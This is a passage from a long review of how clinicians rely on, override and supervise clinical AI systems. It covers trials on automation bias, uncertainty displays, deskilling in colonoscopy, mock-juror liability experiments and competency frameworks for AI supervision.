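In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 breast-cancer clinicians ultrasound images with advice from an AI system that was 81% accurate. High confidence scores increased trust but led clinicians to rely on the system too much, which reduced their diagnostic accuracy. Low scores made them less likely to agree with the AI and slower to decide. Designers would want clinicians to slow down at a low score, so the main danger comes from wrong answers with high scores.

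A clinician can also read the image correctly and still give the AI's number too much weight. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with radiology residents, the residents changed the patient's management to follow a wrong AI risk estimate in 19.4% of the cases where they had chosen the correct breast-imaging category.

AI advice can change clinicians' confidence without changing their diagnosis. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents reread mammograms after seeing AI output. They changed their classification in 9.7% of readings and their confidence in 19.2%. When only their confidence changed, the main reason they gave was that they trusted the AI more than their first judgement. No group reread the images without AI, so some of these changes might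 have happened anyway. Still, if a physician becomes more confident because of the AI and then tells a patient that the doctor and the computer agree, the physician is partly counting the AI's opinion twice.

People can learn to correct for a badly calibrated system, at least under favourable conditions. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 online participants, who were not clinicians, to judge from an AI system's confidence whether its answer was right. Over 50 trials with an overconfident system, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten to 87% in the last ten. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never learned the pattern.

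These participants learned the right answer immediately after every trial. A physician who reviews 50 outputs a month and learns the outcome of one in ten would need ten months to learn 50 outcomes, and an update could change the pattern before then.

### A traffic light beside the advice

After finding that planted errors misled AI-trained physicians, Qazi and colleagues tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They randomised 72 AI-trained physicians to two groups. Both groups assessed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained serious errors. The control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on standard medical tests, and a score and a coloured light for each case.

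The light's color depended on the recommendation's average confidence rating from three AI models made by different companies. Under the trial's registered plan, the light was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that level but below 100%, and green only at 100%. If ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 85%, for example, an average of 80% would turn the light red and 92% would turn it orange.

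Physicians who saw the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), averaged across cases with right and wrong advice. If the whole gain came from the three cases with wrong advice, scores on those rose by about 15 points. But the lights could also have helped physicians accept good advice, or made them reject some of it while catching enough errors to raise the average score. A hospital would need separate results for cases with right and wrong advice to know which happened.

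The lights may also work better on planted errors than on natural ones. The researchers wrote the errors into the advice, so the rating models had not made those mistakes themselves. In real use, language models tend to make similar errors, and one of the three raters, GPT-5.1, was from the same family as the adviser. If all the models share a mistake, the light could easily be orange or green.

### Withholding doubtful predictions

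Another approach is selective prediction, in which the AI gives no answer when its answer is likely to be wrong. Developers often test this in simulations that assume clinicians will decide as they would have without AI when this happens. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states.

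The clinicians treated hospital patients with acute respiratory failure, who were described in written cases. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these or none, and each condition had its own treatment. The clinicians assessed three cases without AI, then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system withheld the predictions likely to do harm and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only the predictions chosen for withholding, about 89% of which were wrong.

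| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented nearly all the extra overtreatment but none of the extra undertreatment. Among 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians missed 31 without AI and 42 when the AI withheld its prediction. The researchers note that undertreatment may be the more harmful error in this condition.

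Clinicians may have taken the lack of an AI prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the disease, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to the other conditions. Clinicians who had used decision support before missed 2 percentage points more treatments than they did without AI, compared with 13 points more for those who had not. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience may not explain the difference.

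These results do not show how withholding affects clinicians' use of correct advice, most of which stayed on the screen. The researchers used the true diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide. A real system would not have those diagnoses, so it would probably hide more correct predictions and show more wrong ones.

### Explanations and citations

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomised 101 radiologists to diagnose 20 cases either without AI or with advice from GPT-4, presented as a single diagnosis, a ranked list of five, or a step-by-step explanation. The table shows how often radiologists followed the AI's leading diagnosis. The ranges depend on whether the accompanying explanation was sound.

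| Format | Followed when the AI was right | Followed when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list of five | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step explanation | 91–94% | 30% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists find the AI's mistakes. The study's table gives little support for this, because radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with the explanation as with the diagnosis alone. Asking GPT-4 to reason in steps also raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so radiologists who saw the explanations received better advice.

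The researchers tried to separate the effect of the format from that of the AI's correctness. The step-by-step format still did better after they adjusted statistically for correctness, but it had no significant advantage when they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. The evidence is clearer that the list of five made wrong advice more persuasive, perhaps because it looked complete and discouraged radiologists from considering other diagnoses. Even that finding rests on few cases, because the AI's leading diagnosis was wrong in only four to seven of the 20, depending on the format.

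Citations let clinicians check an AI's answer against something other than its own reasoning. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answer with passages from guidelines and textbooks, and could then change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

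Before deciding, the physicians judged whether each passage supported the AI's answer. When they had been wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 77% of the time if they thought at least one passage supported it, and 34% of the time otherwise. When they had been right and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases where they thought no passage supported the AI's answer, but in only 8 of 23 where they thought at least one did.

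A passage can discuss the right disease or drug without showing that the answer is correct, and physicians did not reliably notice when this happened. The results do not prove that the citations changed their minds, because the physicians rated the passages after seeing the AI's answer, and those already inclined to accept it may have judged the passages more generously. No physicians saw the answers without citations, a comparison that would have separated these explanations.

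### Does more information overload the reviewer?

A reasonable objection to all these displays is that clinicians already have too much to read. In Spitzer's trial, the step-by-step explanations averaged 189 words, and the single diagnoses averaged 63. At 240 words a minute, reading 60 explanations would take about 47 minutes, compared with 16 minutes for 60 single diagnoses. Rezaeian and colleagues found that some of their explanatory features increased clinicians' stress.

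The effect of an uncertainty display on review time depends on whether it gives clinicians more to read or shows them where to look. In *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked nine physicians to review AI-drawn outlines of infected tissue on spinal scans. For half the scans, a coloured overlay marked where the AI was least certain. Average review time fell from 45.2 to 38.6 seconds with the overlay, which would save nearly seven minutes over 60 scans.

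The physicians also trusted the outlines more with the overlay, at 3.8 out of 5 instead of 3.2. The study measured time, trust and perceived quality but not how many errors the physicians caught, so some of the time saved could have come from looking less carefully at unmarked areas. When the AI had clearly failed, the overlay left the faulty region unmarked 20% of the time.

Hospitals can reduce the load on clinicians by showing a warning only when it should change what they do, and keeping the full explanation one click away. But the absence of a warning must not look like a guarantee that the care is correct, because many visits with a green signal at Penda Health still contained treatment errors.

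### Telling patients what remains uncertain

None of these trials tracked whether the information reached patients. Patients who get an explanation directly from an AI system are probably in a weaker position than clinicians. In the Columbia study of skin conditions, wrong AI advice misled laypeople much more than physicians. *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs* examined radiology explanations that older models wrote for patients. The models presented 88.4% of their most serious errors with high confidence, and their confidence had almost no relationship to their accuracy.

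Clinicians can make the uncertainty clearer by using natural frequencies, which describe risk as counts of people. Suppose 1,000 people have a chest X-ray and 10 of them have lung cancer. The software flags nine of those 10, along with 90 of the 990 people who do not have it. Of the 99 people flagged, nine have cancer, or about one in 11. A patient who hears only that the software finds 90% of cancers and has flagged her X-ray could easily conclude that she has a 90% chance of cancer, because the detection rate leaves out the false alarms.

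**Disclosing the use of AI.** Telling patients what the AI did is more useful than a general notice that the clinic uses AI, because it gives them more to act on. For example, patients can check a visit note written by software for a missing allergy, or mention a symptom that software never asked about when it interviewed them. Disclosure might lower patients' trust by making the doctor seem less involved, or raise it by showing candour. But a change in trust would not by itself show whether disclosure worked, just as higher trust scores in the spinal study did not show better review. A better trial would test whether disclosure helps patients question wrong advice without discouraging them from following good advice.

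Suppose an AI flags a small spot on a patient's X-ray, but the physician believes it is an old scar. The physician could say, "A computer program that checks our X-rays marked a small spot on your lung. Of every 100 people whose X-rays it marks, about 9 have cancer and 91 don't. I think yours is a scar, because it looked the same on your X-ray last year. I could be wrong, so I've asked a second radiologist to look at it this week."

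The figure of 9 in 100 applies to everyone the software flags. An unchanged spot probably means this patient's risk is lower, but the physician has no data on how much lower and should not invent a number. The physician also should not repeat a confidence score from the screen without knowing whether it is calibrated for similar patients. The second radiologist should ideally read the X-ray before seeing either opinion, so that any agreement gives the patient new information.

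## Do lost skills and legal risk discourage clinicians from overruling AI?

Using AI every day could weaken the independent judgement clinicians need to overrule it, and fear of a lawsuit could make them reluctant to act on that judgement.

Even a small loss of skill matters when the AI is accurate. As calculated earlier, reviewers who wrongly change 3% of a 95% accurate system's right answers must correct 57% of its errors just to match the accuracy of the AI alone. If they lose skill and correct 50% of its errors instead of 60%, patients would be better off with the AI alone.

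### Colonoscopy without AI in Poland

The most direct way to look for lost skill is to measure how well clinicians do the same task without the AI. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021 to mark possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Once introduced, the software switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. The researchers compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months or so before AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

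Before AI was introduced, the endoscopists found at least one adenoma or cancer in 28.4% of patients. Afterwards, the rate on days without AI fell to 22.4%. The drop was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about 60 fewer patients with a detected growth in every 1,000.

Other changes at around the same time could explain the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. If the additional patients had fewer adenomas, detection would have fallen even if the endoscopists' skills had not changed. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of patients.

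The results with AI switched on give some support to this explanation. The detection rate was 25.3%, also lower than the 28.4% before AI was introduced, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients would lower detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that using AI lowered unaided detection and so made AI look more helpful by comparison. They think this may also have inflated the benefit of AI in earlier randomised trials.

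The drop also varied between centres and between endoscopists. It was largest, at 12.1 points, in the centre that started with the highest detection rate. The researchers acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually high result to be followed by a more ordinary one. The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men. Five people are too few to show that sex made the difference, but these five account for much of the overall drop.

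Three months is also a short time for endoscopists with an average of nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues argue that endoscopists this experienced were unlikely to change much in that time for other reasons, but their experience also makes a real loss of skill less likely. They suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and less focused when the AI was off. A lapse in attention can harm patients as much as a loss of skill, but it should be easier to reverse.

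### Later studies in Norway and Japan

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian endoscopists performed before they had AI, while they used it and after it was taken away. The table shows how often they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
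|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's unaided detection changed significantly between the first phase and the last. But the experienced group's results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five points to a rise of about two, so they do not rule out a loss nearly as large as the one in Poland. AI also had not helped these endoscopists find more polyps, so they may have relied on it very little and had little opportunity to lose skill.

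The Norwegian endoscopists had stopped using AI by the last phase, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade after endoscopists stop using AI. A hospital that adopts AI permanently is more like the Polish centres.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese centre that put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, so its endoscopists worked both with and without it. Over three years and 4,712 matched patients, detection without AI did not decline. Endoscopists who were already finding adenomas in at least 25% of patients improved in the rooms without AI, while the others showed no significant change.

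This is the best evidence so far that using AI can build skill, but the study had no group of endoscopists who never used AI, so three years of practice alone might have produced the same improvement. The study team also included developers of the system, according to the editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a signal, meaning that it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That seems right, especially since neither later study found a similar loss.

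### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

When an experienced clinician loses a skill, the decline can be measured against their earlier record, and they can probably recover much of the skill with practice. A trainee who has always worked with AI may never acquire the skill. A hospital that looks for falling performance would not notice this, because the trainee's unaided performance would have been low from the start.

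Melbye, Rudebeck and Pasterkamp (2026), in *Chest auscultation*, raise this concern about stethoscopes that use AI to classify heart and lung sounds. A student who reads the diagnosis from a screen may never learn to tell the fine crackles of pneumonia from the coarser ones of chronic lung disease. They note that doctors' skill with the stethoscope was declining before AI arrived. They think AI could teach the skill if learners first interpret the sounds themselves and then compare their answer with the AI's. Their article is an essay and does not test the idea.

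The colonoscopy studies provide little evidence about beginners. All the Polish endoscopists were experienced, the Japanese researchers excluded procedures by novices, and the Norwegian endoscopists had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before they joined. The less experienced Norwegians did not get worse, which is somewhat reassuring. But three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase, and the first and last phases were about 17 months apart on average, so ordinary improvement with practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

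*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a review of five randomised trials with 3,158 patients, found that AI helped these endoscopists detect more adenomas while they used it. The reviewers' priority for future research is how using AI affects trainees' later performance without it.

### Why dismissing an alarm is legally risky

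A patient who sues for malpractice generally has to show that the clinician breached a duty of care and that the breach caused the injury. Clinicians still have that duty when they follow an AI system. Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) explain in *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* that courts ask what a reasonably competent practitioner would have done with the information and resources available. A clinician can therefore face a claim for following wrong AI advice or for rejecting correct advice.

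When an AI system raises an alarm, overruling it carries more legal risk than following it. The chest X-ray software in the earlier example flags 99 people, nine of whom have lung cancer. A radiologist who orders a CT scan for all 99 gives 90 people an unnecessary scan but is unlikely to be sued for missing a cancer. Another radiologist correctly dismisses 80 of the false alarms but also dismisses one of the nine cancers. The 80 people who avoid a scan will probably never know it, but the person whose cancer was missed has grounds for a lawsuit and a record showing that the software found it.

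Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, worries that this pressure will lead to more "defensive medicine", in which doctors order tests mainly to protect themselves. The pressure is weaker when the AI reports that nothing is wrong, because a clinician who disagrees can order another test with little legal risk.

### What mock jurors think

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026), an Axios article, reports on experiments that Bernstein and colleagues published in NEJM AI in June 2025. The experiments had more than 1,300 participants, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Participants read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed that caused permanent brain damage or a lung cancer that killed the patient. When an AI system had flagged the problem,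 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the cancer case.

Participants were less likely to side with the patient if the AI had also missed the problem, or if they learned how often the AI made mistakes. So a radiologist who misses a problem may be safer in court if the AI missed it too than if the AI found it, although the patient suffers the same harm. But the two percentages do not show how much disagreeing with the AI adds to the legal risk, because many people would side with a badly injured patient anyway, and Bettelheim does not give the figures for the comparison groups.

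Two other experiments tested both accepting and rejecting AI advice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (2021), Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer asked US adults about a physician treating ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of chemotherapy or one five times as high, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient always came to harm. Participants rated the physician's decision on a seven-point scale, with higher numbers meaning more reasonable.

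In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with US adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the patient received.

| Participants | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Non-standard dose, AI agreed | Non-standard dose, AI disagreed |
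|---|---|---|---|---|
| US adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults, 2023 | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians, 2023–24 | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints the 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

Among US adults, going against the AI lowered the rating by 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose the physician gave, but by only 0.42 points in 2023. Americans may have become less inclined to assume that AI is right, but the change could also be because the researchers recruited the two samples through different companies.

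When the AI recommended the standard dose, physicians who gave the unusual one instead received lower ratings in every group than those who accepted the advice. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, rejecting it was rated about as reasonable as accepting it, although accepting had a small advantage in 2020. These results suggest that clinicians take a much bigger legal risk by overriding conventional advice than by overriding unusual advice.

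### How much the experiments show about real lawsuits

Participants in these experiments read a short description and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts for each side and deliberate together. Tobia and colleagues note that only a fraction of malpractice suits reach a jury. Every scenario starts with an injured patient, so the experiments do not measure how likely an override is to cause an injury. The researchers also did not test whether fear of a lawsuit changes how often clinicians override AI.

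Court decisions offer little guidance so far. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes a wrongful death case in Alabama in which the developer of software that screened for heart abnormalities avoided liability because its licensing agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. If other courts follow that reasoning, a developer could protect itself by requiring a clinician's sign-off. But Martin Hilbert, a University of California, Davis professor who studies algorithms in society, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are holding companies responsible for what their AI systems do.

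### Practising without AI

Hospitals could schedule regular work without AI to maintain clinicians' skills, but the evidence does not settle whether this helps. The Polish centres already had AI-free days, and detection on those days was lower than before. If AI caused that drop, switching it off from time to time is not enough to prevent it. The Japanese centre also mixed work with and without AI, but saw no decline.

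Working without AI can also harm patients. In Norway, the less experienced endoscopists found polyps in about eight more patients per 100 while they were using it. Radiologists and pathologists can avoid this risk by practising on old images with known diagnoses. Endoscopists can practise partly on recorded video, but watching it does not teach them to steer the instrument and search the bowel.

Cognitive forcing, in which clinicians answer before they see the AI's output, did not reliably improve accuracy in the earlier experiments, but it may protect clinicians legally. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a preprint from Bernstein's team, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. 74.7% sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result, compared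 with 52.9% when the radiologist had read it first without AI and then again with it.

The radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion in both versions, so the 22-point difference reflects how careful the process looked rather than how well it protected the patient. AJMC (2026) adds that nobody knows whether a double reading would also reduce liability when the AI misses the problem. It could even increase liability. If a radiologist first reports a tumour and then withdraws the finding because the AI detected nothing, the record will show that the first reading was right.

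### Recording the reasons for an override

Santangelo and colleagues want clinicians to document when they rely on AI and when they override it, because an undocumented override can weaken patient safety and a legal defence. A useful note gives a reason that someone else can check, such as "spot unchanged since last year's X-ray". Since mock jurors became more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate, hospitals should also record how often each tool raises false alarms.

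Requiring written reasons could discourage overrides if clinicians have to give them only when they disagree with the AI. A physician who overrides 12 outputs a day and takes a minute to explain each override would spend 12 minutes on explanations, while accepting all 12 would take a few clicks. A hospital could reduce this imbalance by asking clinicians to explain some acceptances too, particularly where a mistake would be serious. None of the jury experiments tested whether a written reason protects the clinician.

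### Sharing liability with hospitals and developers

Santangelo and colleagues describe how responsibility might fall on clinicians, developers or hospitals. A clinician who follows an obviously implausible output without checking it may be negligent. The developer's responsibility becomes more important if the software fails despite proper use, and the hospital's becomes more important if it installs the software without local testing, training or enough staff. Real cases will often involve more than one of these failures. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, but national law will still govern causation and professional fault.

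In November 2026, the AMA called for US laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product that they used as intended injures a patient. It also wants hospitals, insurers and vendors to be responsible for harm from AI tools that they require physicians to use. AI companies, it says, should have to carry liability insurance and disclose performance data. The AMA argues that physicians often cannot check what went into a recommendation, such as whether the software had complete laboratory results. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring the systems.

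The AMA makes a good case that physicians should not be liable for faults in AI products that they could not have found. But a liability shield for harm caused by these products would mainly help physicians who follow wrong advice. It would do little for physicians who reject correct advice, because their own decision would have caused the harm. The shield would therefore make accepting the AI's output even safer, legally, than overriding it. To avoid adding to the pressure to accept AI output, lawmakers would also have to protect physicians who override it for reasons that other competent physicians would accept.

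## Which competencies supervision requires and whether they can be taught

A physician can know what automation bias is and still follow wrong advice. In the trial of physicians trained in AI, errors planted in the AI's advice lowered scores even though the physicians had taken a 20-hour course. A definition of competence in supervising AI should therefore describe actions an examiner can observe.

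### Seven competencies an examiner could observe

Yang and colleagues name three competencies that supervision would require: interpreting outputs in light of a system's known limits, detecting drift, and communicating uncertainty to patients. Santangelo and colleagues' longer list includes recognising patients unlike those the system was built for, documenting when the clinician relied on or overrode the AI, and reporting incidents. In *6.0 Artificial Intelligence*, the AI chapter of a framework for National Health Service (NHS) staff in England, Health Education England also expects clinicians to keep a service running when AI fails and to maintain their own skills.

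The table combines these into seven competencies, with an illustrative test for each.

| Competency | Test | What a competent clinician does |
|---|---|---|
| Judging an output against the system's limits | A risk score appears for a child, but the developer tested it only on adults | Says that the score does not apply and assesses the child without it |
| Deciding when to override | A set of outputs includes some that are wrong | Keeps the right ones, and replaces the wrong ones with a safe decision |
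| Recording why | The clinician overrides one output and accepts another with high stakes | Gives reasons that a colleague could check against the record |
| Spotting and reporting suspected drift | Odd results begin after a new scanner arrives | Reports the pattern, with examples and dates, to the person responsible |
| Escalating or stopping use | A tool shows results for the wrong patient | Stops using it, warns colleagues and contacts someone who can suspend it |
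| Explaining uncertainty | An actor plays a patient whose X-ray the AI has flagged | Explains the risk so that the actor can repeat it accurately |
| Working without the AI | The clinician handles similar cases with the software off | Meets the standard expected of clinicians who work unaided |

Some of these tests are fair only if the hospital has made sure that clinicians know the AI system's limits, so they can compare outputs with them, and that someone is responsible for receiving reports of drift. To pass the drift test, a clinician only has to describe a suspicion well, because proving a modest rise in errors can take one physician years.

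### Three competency frameworks

Davies, Abdulhussein and colleagues (2023) based the NHS's *AI and Digital Healthcare Technologies Capability framework* on a literature review and three online workshops: one for early-career digital leaders, one for industry representatives from companies such as Google Health, and one for educators and subject experts. They revised their draft after 49 people answered a survey.

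The framework assigns each statement to one or more of five roles. Users are the clinicians and other staff who work with AI. Embedders, who include IT teams and clinical safety officers, put it into service. Creators build it, Drivers lead commissioning and digital change, and Shapers include policymakers and regulators.

Under the AI chapter, Users should know how to respond when AI contradicts their judgement, switch to another process if the AI fails, and share what they learn from failures. However, the statement that names automation bias applies only to Drivers and Embedders. The statement for Users is vaguer and says they should be aware of how AI may influence their decisions. The chapter's sections on using and evaluating AI do not mention recording the reasons for an override. The chapter also describes all healthcare AI as "narrow", meaning trained for one specific task, which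 no longer fits the general-purpose language models that many clinicians use.

*The Digital Health Competencies in Medical Education Framework* (Car, Ong and colleagues, 2025) presents DECODE, a framework for medical schools that covers all of digital health. The researchers developed it through a Delphi survey, in which experts rate proposals over several rounds. The first round began in December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, and drew 211 experts from 79 countries. Of the 149 who also took part in the second round, 94% worked at a university and about half had a clinical role.

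One of DECODE's 19 competencies is about AI. It requires graduates to "identify the scope" of AI in health care and "describe" how it could improve outcomes. Students could do both in a written exam without having to reject a wrong output. Of the framework's 178 learning outcomes, 119 concern knowledge, 35 skills and 24 behaviour. *Designing a modular digital health curriculum for pharmacy education* reports that pharmacy educators who considered adapting DECODE criticised its passive language. Car and colleagues leave methods of assessment to future work and say that standard licensing exams do not yet cover these competencies.

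A recent white paper reviewed 445 studies and 23 frameworks, including DECODE and the NHS framework. *Clinical competency in the age of AI*, a summary from the UK patient-safety organisation Patient Safety Learning, reports that existing frameworks mostly expect frontline staff only to be aware of the skills that matter most for safety. These include appraising AI recommendations critically, detecting biased outputs and escalating problems. The criticism is fair for the NHS framework's treatment of automation bias, but less so for its statements about switching to another process and maintaining skills, which describe actions.

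The white paper proposes five competency domains: technical understanding, critical appraisal, equity awareness, knowledge of safety governance, and maintaining professional identity. It specifies each domain for three career stages. None of the five is specifically about explaining uncertainty to patients or working without AI.

The summary also overstates some of its evidence. It says the Polish endoscopists' skill "had atrophied", although a change in patients could explain the drop in detection. It treats override rates of 90% to 96% as a sign that clinicians are making less effort, but correct rejections can produce rates nearly that high.

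The NHS framework and DECODE are based on literature reviews and expert agreement, and the white paper is based on a narrative synthesis of earlier research. These methods can establish what educators and researchers think clinicians need, but not whether clinicians who meet the standards catch more AI errors.

### What every clinician needs and what others should do

Davies and colleagues compare AI with an MRI scanner. A clinician can use a scanner without being an expert in physics, but needs to know when to use it, how to interpret the results and how to explain them to patients.

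Suppose an update causes an AI scribe to leave some allergies out of its notes. Any clinician who uses the scribe should be able to notice when the note for a patient they have just seen is missing an allergy, correct it and report the problem. A monitoring team should then compare a sample of notes with recordings of the visits to find out how often the scribe leaves out allergies. A clinical safety officer should decide whether to suspend the scribe, and arrange for someone to check the notes clinicians have already signed. A specialist who leads the use of AI in a department, such as a senior anaesthetist, should work out which patients a missing allergy would endanger most and set temporary rules for them.

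The NHS framework divides the work similarly, assigning Drivers and Embedders to watch for declining performance. Giving them sole responsibility for understanding automation bias makes less sense, because Users are the most exposed to it.

The frameworks also disagree about how much statistics clinicians need to know. Health Education England expects only Creators and Embedders to be familiar with measures such as sensitivity and calibration, while Santangelo and colleagues want clinicians to understand what performance measures mean and where they fall short. A reasonable compromise would be for every clinician to know, for each tool at their own hospital, what share of its warnings are right and what share of cases it misses. Setting alert thresholds and comparing products could remain specialist work.

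Medical schools have good reason to keep the common core small because, as Car and colleagues point out, adding material to a full curriculum means removing something else. The pharmacy educators likewise distinguished between what every graduate must be able to do, what graduates need only be aware of, and what can wait for postgraduate training.

### Evidence that training changes performance

*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant new study. Second-year medical students received a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, followed by a diagnostic case. They ranked the possible diagnoses, consulted an AI chatbot and ranked them again. Of 185 students, 65 became more accurate after using the AI, 26 became less accurate and 94 did not change. Students who had done worst before using the AI gained the most.

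Both rankings came after the lecture, so the difference between them measures the effect of the AI, not the teaching. Testing whether the lecture helped would have required a comparison group of students who did not attend it. The trial of AI-trained physicians also lacked an untrained comparison group.

The students' impressions were a poor guide to whether the AI had helped. Those whose accuracy improved and those whose accuracy fell both rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did. Clinicians on a course who are asked afterwards whether they used AI well could therefore answer confidently even if the AI had not helped them.

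There is better evidence that clinical experience protects people from wrong advice, although this evidence does not concern AI courses. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a radiography study, wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among students and 4.3% among qualified radiographers. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the breast-imaging simulation, the odds of automation bias were about 91% lower among the more senior residents. That study had only 20 residents, and senior clinicians may differ from juniors in ways other than training. Even so, the pattern suggests that teaching people to read mammograms well may help them reject wrong suggestions more than teaching them how language models work.

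Regular feedback also seems to change what clinicians do. At Penda Health, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who could see AI alerts learned to make fewer of the common mistakes that triggered them. The share of these clinicians' visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell over time, so they were avoiding more mistakes before the tool corrected them. But avoiding mistakes that the AI can detect is a different skill from noticing when the AI is wrong.

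Li and Steyvers came closer to testing the second skill. Their online participants were not clinicians, but their improvement supports practising on cases with immediate feedback rather than only attending lectures.

Several educators already recommend similar training. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* suggests simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice and a pause whenever the AI's output conflicts with what the clinician finds at the bedside. *When clinical AI and learner reasoning conflict* (2026) proposes a four-stage method for teaching learners to handle such conflicts: surface the disagreement, explore it, evaluate it and decide. Neither paper reports a trial of its method.

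None of these studies randomly assigned clinicians to AI training or no training and then measured how well they distinguished right from wrong advice. A direct test would do that and repeat the measurement months later to see whether the effect lasted. The case for training clinicians to record their reasons, report drift and stop using a system rests on expert opinion. So far, the evidence shows only that people can learn to judge AI advice better under favourable conditions, and no one has shown that a course makes practising clinicians better at it.

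### An assessment with planted errors

Researchers call the underlying skill appropriate reliance, the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) warns that someone can perform well with an accurate system simply by following its advice. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) reports that, in controlled studies of AI second opinions, ignoring good advice was a more common and more consequential problem than following bad advice.

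People can score higher overall with AI advice without getting better at judging when it is wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested several ways of displaying advice from an AI system that was right in 75% of trials, so anyone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 75%. The most detailed display raised the share of correct responses from 61.8% to 66.9%, but participants had only become more willing to agree with the AI. They accepted right advice more often (77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%) and rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%).

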